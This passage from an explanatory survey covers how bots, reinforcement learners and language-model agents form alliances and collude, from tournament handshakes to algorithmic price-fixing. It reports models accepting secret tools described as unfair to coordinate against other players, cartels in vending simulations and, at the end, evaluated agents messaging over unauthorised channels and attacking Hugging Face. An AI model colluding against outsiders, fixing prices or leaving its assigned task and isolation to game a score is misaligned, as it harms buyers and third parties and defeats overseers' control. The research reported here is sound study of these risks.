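The programs with handshakes were the hardest to displace, but the best invader was a machine trained only to score points. A single copy of it took over a population of 14 in 21% of cases, compared with the 7% expected by chance.

A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose programs with a handshake and outsiders each average 3 points per round against their own kind and 1 against the other. A lone outsider among 13 programs with a handshake then averages 1 point, while each of them averages about 2.8. If the numbers are reversed, the lone program with a handshake averages 1 and the outsiders average about 2.8. Recognition therefore protects a strategy that is already common but makes it harder for a rare one to spread.

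TF1 and TF2 identified partners by their opening moves, so they could not tell a copy from another program that opened the same way. Fortress3 and Fortress4, two strategies by other programmers, happened to have a similar handshake, and TF2 cooperated with them. An outsider that didn't know the opening could do little to protect itself except defect in return, like the outsiders that faced Southampton's helpers.

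Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training objective, because the machines trained to maximise their own scores didn't appear to develop any. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, since TF3 had the same one as the machines with handshakes and didn't develop one. TF3 also had half as many states, trained in a smaller population and faced noise in 1% of moves, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. The researchers warn that handshakes might be less effective with more noise.

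Rock-paper-scissors bots with the same objective would have much less reason to recognise their copies, because under the usual scoring two copies can't raise their average score with a handshake.

### Why independent learners failed to form alliances

Agents that each learn to maximise their own reward may miss an alliance that would benefit them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. They began with two three-player games in which each player picks move A or B and the winners share 1 point.

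A player that makes a different move from the other two loses in Matching and wins the whole point in Odd One Out. If all three make the same move in either game, each scores 1/3. The table gives a learner's score when the third player always picks A.

| Game | Learner's move | Other learner picks A | Other learner picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Matching | B | 0 | 1/2 |
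| Odd One Out | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| Odd One Out | B | 1 | 0 |

In Matching, the learners would do best if both picked B, which gives them 1/2 each and the stubborn player nothing. But a learner that picks B while the other doesn't scores zero, and A is never worse than B. Both learners therefore settled on A and scored 1/3 each, unless they started out playing B.

The stubborn player did well only because the learners failed to cooperate. It would score nothing by always playing A against two partners that reliably matched each other. It could guarantee an average of 1/6 by playing randomly, because it would match the partners half the time and score 1/3 each time it did.

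In Odd One Out, each learner has an incentive to pick B, because a learner that picks it alone wins the whole point. If both pick B, however, the stubborn player wins. The learners tended towards both picking B, though small differences in their starting points or learning rates could change the result. They would average 3/8 of a point each if they independently picked A three-quarters of the time, and 1/2 if they could agree to take turns picking B.

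Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two moves, and found that a stubborn player could create this kind of dilemma in 54% of them.

They then tested a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of its original chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end scores 1 point, which is split equally if players tie for first. If everyone always discards, all three tie and score 1/3 each. Two players that give each other chips can tie for first and score 1/2 each, but each would do better to accept a gift without returning it.

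Three independent learners quickly stopped giving chips away and ended in a three-way tie, without forming an alliance. The researchers then replaced one of them with a bot that copied the actions of one of the remaining learners. That learner began giving the bot chips, because the bot returned each gift, and the two shut out the third player.

Contracts solved the problem by letting each player name a partner and propose an action for both of them on every turn. If two players submitted identical contracts, they had to carry out the agreed actions. When only two of the three learners could sign contracts, those two reached a two-way tie that excluded the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated throughout training.

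The researchers also tried contracts that a player could break. A player had six steps to keep its promise, or it lost 1 point. During training, the system sometimes forced players to offer matching contracts, because otherwise they would have learned to avoid the penalty by never signing. The players first agreed to discard chips and later learned that exchanging them was better. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners sometimes broke their promises.

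The contracts named a particular partner, but the learners had no lasting preference for that partner. In the first contract experiment, the researchers in effect chose the target by leaving one learner unable to sign. That learner couldn't win by changing its own moves, since a player can only give away or discard its chips. It could break the partners' tie by giving one of them a chip, but threatening to do so would work only if the partners learned to respond to the threat.

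These experiments are good evidence that independent learning often misses profitable alliances, but they cover only small games and one family of learning methods. In 2020, Hughes and colleagues still considered it an open problem to learn lasting, adaptable alliances without human data.

### Newer work on cooperation and collusion

One way around the problem is to train an agent to consider how its moves will change what the other agent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two earlier examples. Agents trained with a method called LOLA rediscovered tit-for-tat, and agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion, a strategy that pushes an opponent to cooperate while taking the larger share of the gains. Both strategies respond to the opponent's moves, so neither required the agent to recognise a particular opponent.

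Extorting one opponent doesn't necessarily help a strategy spread through a group. In the tests by Knight and colleagues, the most successful extortion strategy ranked 16th as an invader in a population of two, but 145th in a population of 14. Extortioners tend to do badly against their own copies, whereas programs with handshakes do well against theirs.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without building in assumptions about how the other player learns. The agents were sequence models, neural networks that base each action on the history so far, and they trained against a varied set of opponents. They learned to adapt to the current opponent within an episode, which made it possible for them to learn to cooperate. Much like EA2, they inferred how an opponent behaved and did not need its identity.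 The result concerns cooperation among self-interested agents, not an alliance against an outsider.

Learning agents can also harm a third party without choosing it as a target. Sellers that keep prices high together take money from buyers, who aren't players in the pricing game. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) links higher prices to lasting partnerships. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that this kind of collusion can occur among agents that minimise external regret, which means that in the long run they do about as well as the best single fixed action would have done. Earlier experiments had found collusion among sellers using Q-learning and commercial language models.

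They also identify a broad class of learning methods that can't collude in these markets. Agents using them almost never choose a dominated action, meaning one that always earns less than some other action, or an action that becomes dominated once other dominated actions are removed. This could protect buyers, but only if the sellers use such methods. The result doesn't rule out collusion in rock-paper-scissors, where no move is dominated.

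Other agents have learned whom to attack together and how to divide the work, but within teams already set by the game. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained to divide into smaller groups in the battle game StarCraft. In a fight between three ranged units and five enemies, one unit drew the enemies' fire while the other two attacked a single enemy. The units then formed new groups and repeated the tactic.

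### Rock-paper-scissors among learning agents

No known rock-paper-scissors tournament has produced bots that learned unprompted to side against one player. An agent rewarded only for its own points has no reason to learn to give points to a partner.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for learning agents, includes an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors. Players collect resources that represent the three moves, then meet in pairs. Each encounter adds 10 points to the winner's score and takes 10 from the loser's. In one test, a single trained agent joins seven bots that each commit to one move, and it has to watch what an opponent is collecting before choosing its own move.

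The designers note that a zero-sum game with more than two players allows alliances in principle, but they saw no way to collude in this one because players gain points only in pairwise encounters. Feeding would still be possible if a programmer rewarded two agents for their best joint placing.

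## Language-model agents as competitors and partners

The learners in the Gifting game had to discover by trial and error that they could form an alliance. Language models have a head start, because their training text includes accounts of cartels and alliances, and because in many games they can propose a deal in words. A prompt or the rules may instruct them to coordinate, the game may merely permit it, or they may do it unprompted.

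In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish collusion from miscoordination and conflict, and give petrol pricing in Germany as an example of collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) cite that report in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, where they describe collusion as some agents coordinating to advance their own interests at the expense of other participants. Their formal definition requires every member of the group to score more than it would without the arrangement, and every outsider to score less. Partners that share the gains fit this definition, but a helper that loses on purpose fits it only if its partner's success counts as its own.

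### Secret alliances in a card game

Zeng and Rudzicz tested language models in Liar's Bar, a four-player card game. A player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a greater risk of elimination.

The researchers offered a player one of two secret tools, a private message channel or private strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, and both the player and the chosen partner could refuse it. The hints amounted to instructions not to challenge each other, while the channel only allowed the partners to coordinate.

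Four small open-weight models played sequences of 50 games, with the tools introduced at game 20. The researchers used three random seeds and compared the results with those from games without tools. The table gives the averages for players who shared a message channel.

| | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Bluff rate | 43.9% | 51.4% |
| Points per game | 10.33 | 31.80 |

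The partners bluffed only slightly more often but scored three times as much. Of the 1,869 messages from 31 games, 79.6% shared hidden cards, 73.7% promised not to challenge the partner, and 73.6% selected a target. The models therefore used the channel to agree on whom to attack, although nobody had told them to.

Messages alone would be weak evidence of collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of language-model agents in cooperative tasks, describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan. In Liar's Bar, the lower challenge rate suggests that the partners did act on their plan. But if two partners sit side by side, only one of them judges the other's claims, so keeping the promise would cut their combined challenge rate only to about 49%. The partners may also have challenged outsiders less, or eliminations may have left them facing each other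 more often.

The second game, Cleanup, rewards players for collecting apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river. Players can also freeze each other for five steps. When two players shared a channel, the other players' scores almost stopped rising. An index of equality, which is 1 when all players earn the same, fell from 0.937 to 0.670.

### Which models accepted

The researchers also offered the tools to twelve models without playing out the games. They offered each tool 500 times to each small model and 100 times to each larger one. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, even though the researchers described the tools as unfair in the offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

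Neutral wording changed both refusals. When the offer still promised private access but did not mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. A model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse the same advantage if it were described differently.

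Accepting a tool didn't always produce an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. The list of possible partners was in random order, so GPT-4.1 wasn't just picking the first name.

Some models may have seen the tool as a legitimate part of the game, because the offer came from the game's designer. Without that attribution, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B stopped accepting it. Eight other models still accepted at least 96% of the time, so the attribution explains only part of the result. The instruction to maximise points also mattered for some models. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel.

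These results are good evidence of what models will agree to, but the evidence of what they do afterwards is weaker because it comes from small models and three random seeds.

### Games that already have alliances

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate in private and that their promises aren't binding. Alliances against a third player are therefore permitted and expected.

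Language models make alliances but often don't keep them. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral, which required them to give up less. They broke promises to their neighbours especially often. The opponents were mainly two small models, Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small. Some broken promises may have been mistakes, since a model can offer support it plans to give and then fail to enter the right order.

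The rules of Among Us assign each player to a side. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the game, in which hidden impostors try to survive until they equal the crew in number, while the crew tries to finish its tasks or eject them. The impostors are instructed to cooperate, so their cooperation provides little evidence of whether models would choose to gang up on someone.

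### Copies and shared habits

Copies of one model can help each other without recognising each other. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a possible case in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. The researchers played Solly, a program they had trained, against language models. In preliminary games with more than two players, they suspected "a subtle form of collusion" between the language models.

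The models all bid according to their own hands, did not account for bluffing, and treated the other bids as honest. Their bids gave one another reliable information, but the bids were public, so an outsider could use it too. The researchers expected people to notice this quickly and beat the models easily. This pattern looks more like a shared weakness than a coalition, and the researchers did not establish how much it helped the models.

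*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games and matched 16 of them with each other. Most of the 16 cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often.

Extra cooperation between copies doesn't prove that they recognize each other. Tit-for-tat also cooperates more with a copy of itself than with opponents that defect. Some of the language models responded similarly. Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with a program that always cooperated, but cooperated much less with one that always defected.

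Language models can make this adjustment quickly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested them in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, sometimes better, and responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. A model with this ability can identify a cooperative partner from that player's moves, as EA2 did in the Lemonade Stand Game.

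*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with their own copies and with each other. The models chose how much to produce, and the researchers ran 90 games under each set of market rules. Pairs of copies did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

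Language models can also write the bots. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read their opponent's code before choosing a move, as the bots could in the 2020 Darwin Game. The models revised their programs over repeated two-player games, and the researchers also tested the programs in evolving populations. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive.

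The clones in the Darwin Game checked the text of each other's code, but a program can instead try to prove what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies eight programs, including DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). The researchers proved the outcome for every pair, writing some proofs by hand and obtaining others from a language-model agent. They checked the proofs by computer.

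Such a check would not have kept Multicore's impostor out of the 2020 clique, because the impostor did cooperate with the clones. To exclude it, the clones would have had to prove something about how it treated the bots outside the clique.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competing sellers can keep prices high without recognising each other or exchanging a message. Calvano and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs each sold one product that cost 1 to make, and chose their prices at the same time. If they charged $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$'s share of potential customers was

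$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. When both firms charge 1.473, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925. The table gives the row firm's profit per 100 potential customers at these two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
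| **Charge 1.473** | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| **Charge 1.925** | 11.8 | 33.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the lower price amounts to defecting.

Each program used Q-learning. It kept a table of how much it expected to earn in the long run from each of 15 prices, given the two prices in the previous period. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, it updated one entry:

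$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow 0.85\,Q(s,p)+0.15\left[\pi+0.95\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the new situation. It usually charged the price with the highest entry but sometimes tried one at random, and it did this less and less often as training went on.

Prices settled well above 1.473. When Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a period, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. The researchers interpreted this as reward and punishment, in which undercutting a rival starts a price war and is therefore unprofitable.

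### Were the programs really punishing each other?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and turned learning off before testing them. They measured prices on an index that equals 0 at a price of 1.473 and 1 at a price of 1.925. The pairs averaged 0.67, so the high prices were easy to reproduce, but the study found less support for the explanation of those prices.

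| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price | Rival cuts its price in 1,013 pairs |
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | Rival cuts its price in 960 pairs |
| Match each program with one from another pair | Index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the profit from a one-period price cut | The cut loses money in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the rival | Profit rises by 17.5% on average |

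A rival that cuts its price after an increase isn't specifically punishing undercutting. The return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment too. With learning off, each program's price depends only on the last two prices, so the pair must eventually settle on fixed prices or repeat a cycle. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same fixed prices or cycle, so those pairs would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance.

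The researchers also matched each program with an opponent that charged a high price until undercut, then charged 1.473 forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programs had never trained against such an opponent and may not have learned how it would respond.

The last two results in the table are the most useful. The rival's response makes a simple price cut unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a program with access to its rival's entire table could usually find a better plan, so high prices survive partly because the programs stop experimenting before they find one. Training five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, only reduced the average gain from the best plan to 10.4%.

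Changing partners destroyed most of the coordination, even though no program had a recognition signal. Each program had learned to respond to the prices its own partner usually charged, and a new partner's prices led it into situations it had rarely met in training. So if two bots do well together and badly with everyone else, a tournament organiser still can't tell whether they recognise each other. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners, but with learning left on, and profits fell sharply before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods.

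In other studies, pricing programs reach high prices without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes research in which programs experiment in step with each other. If both happen to try high prices at the same time, each gets good results from its high price and may keep it. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models sellers that estimate demand from past data and maximise only their current profit, so threats about the future cannot affect their prices. Their prices still rise to collusive levels from time to time, then fall back.

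Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires rewards and punishments, with a broader one that includes any price above the competitive level. Harrington's definition identifies a strategy that sellers could be told to stop using, while the broader one covers the harm to buyers, who pay the same high price either way. The difference also matters legally, because collusion in law requires an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful.

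Lee cites some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in local two-firm markets after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that interaction between the programs raises prices, though it doesn't show how.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs a long training period before it can set prices well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested GPT-4, which needed no additional training, in the same market. Two agents set prices for 300 periods without communicating. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer program.

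The researchers ran 21 games with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should not undermine its profits, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above 1.473, but the first produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. The agents coordinated without being told to, although how strongly they did so depended on a few words in the instructions.

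The agents wrote plans for themselves after each period, and some plans warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, and had the agent choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Replacing the plan with one about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. In both cases the researchers also deleted the agent's notes on what it had learned, but that deletion can't explain changes in opposite directions. The plans did affect prices, but only by about 4% of the monopoly markup of 0.925.

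The evidence for punishment is weaker. With the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its price by an average of about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10, and that response shrank by roughly half in each following period. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period, the demand formula above implies that the firm making the cut gains about 2.8 per 100 potential customers and later loses only about 1.1 from a response of this size, so the average response wouldn't deter the cut. The agents may still have avoided price cuts because they expected a stronger reaction, or they may have reacted more strongly to larger cuts than the average suggests.

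Fish and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and with different pricing agents for the two firms. When they asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices could lead to collusion, it replied that it would not help anyone collude, so asking a model is a poor way for a seller to rule out collusion.

Lee tested mixed markets more thoroughly, with four firms and inexpensive models from four companies. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods, without communication.

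| Four copies of | Share of the extra monopoly profit earned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT firms didn't fail by competing too hard. They raised prices so far above the monopoly level that too many customers bought nothing.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Compared with what the single-model results would suggest, markets with Gemini were more collusive, because Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down.

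Gemini earned less in mixed markets than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. It was instructed to maximise its own profit, though in a results table it could look as if it were giving up profit to help the other two. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

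### Cartels by email

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines and try to finish with the most money. They can email each other, so they can make explicit agreements. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it found less price-fixing with the later model, but still some.

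Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

These agreements were not very reliable. In a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

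A cartel that includes every seller takes money from customers without singling out a competitor. If it raises all the sellers' profits equally, their ranking doesn't change, so a model trying to finish first has a reason to break it. Fable 5 came closer to targeting a rival when it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies and then dictate that competitor's prices. But it acted alone, so this wasn't a coalition either.

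### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions conflicted with their assigned tasks and that they communicated through unauthorised channels. Nobody had told the agents to work together, so the incident is strong evidence that language-model agents can coordinate in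 large numbers without instructions. It differs from a tournament coalition because the agents had no rival players to hold back and no shared ranking in which to help a partner rise.
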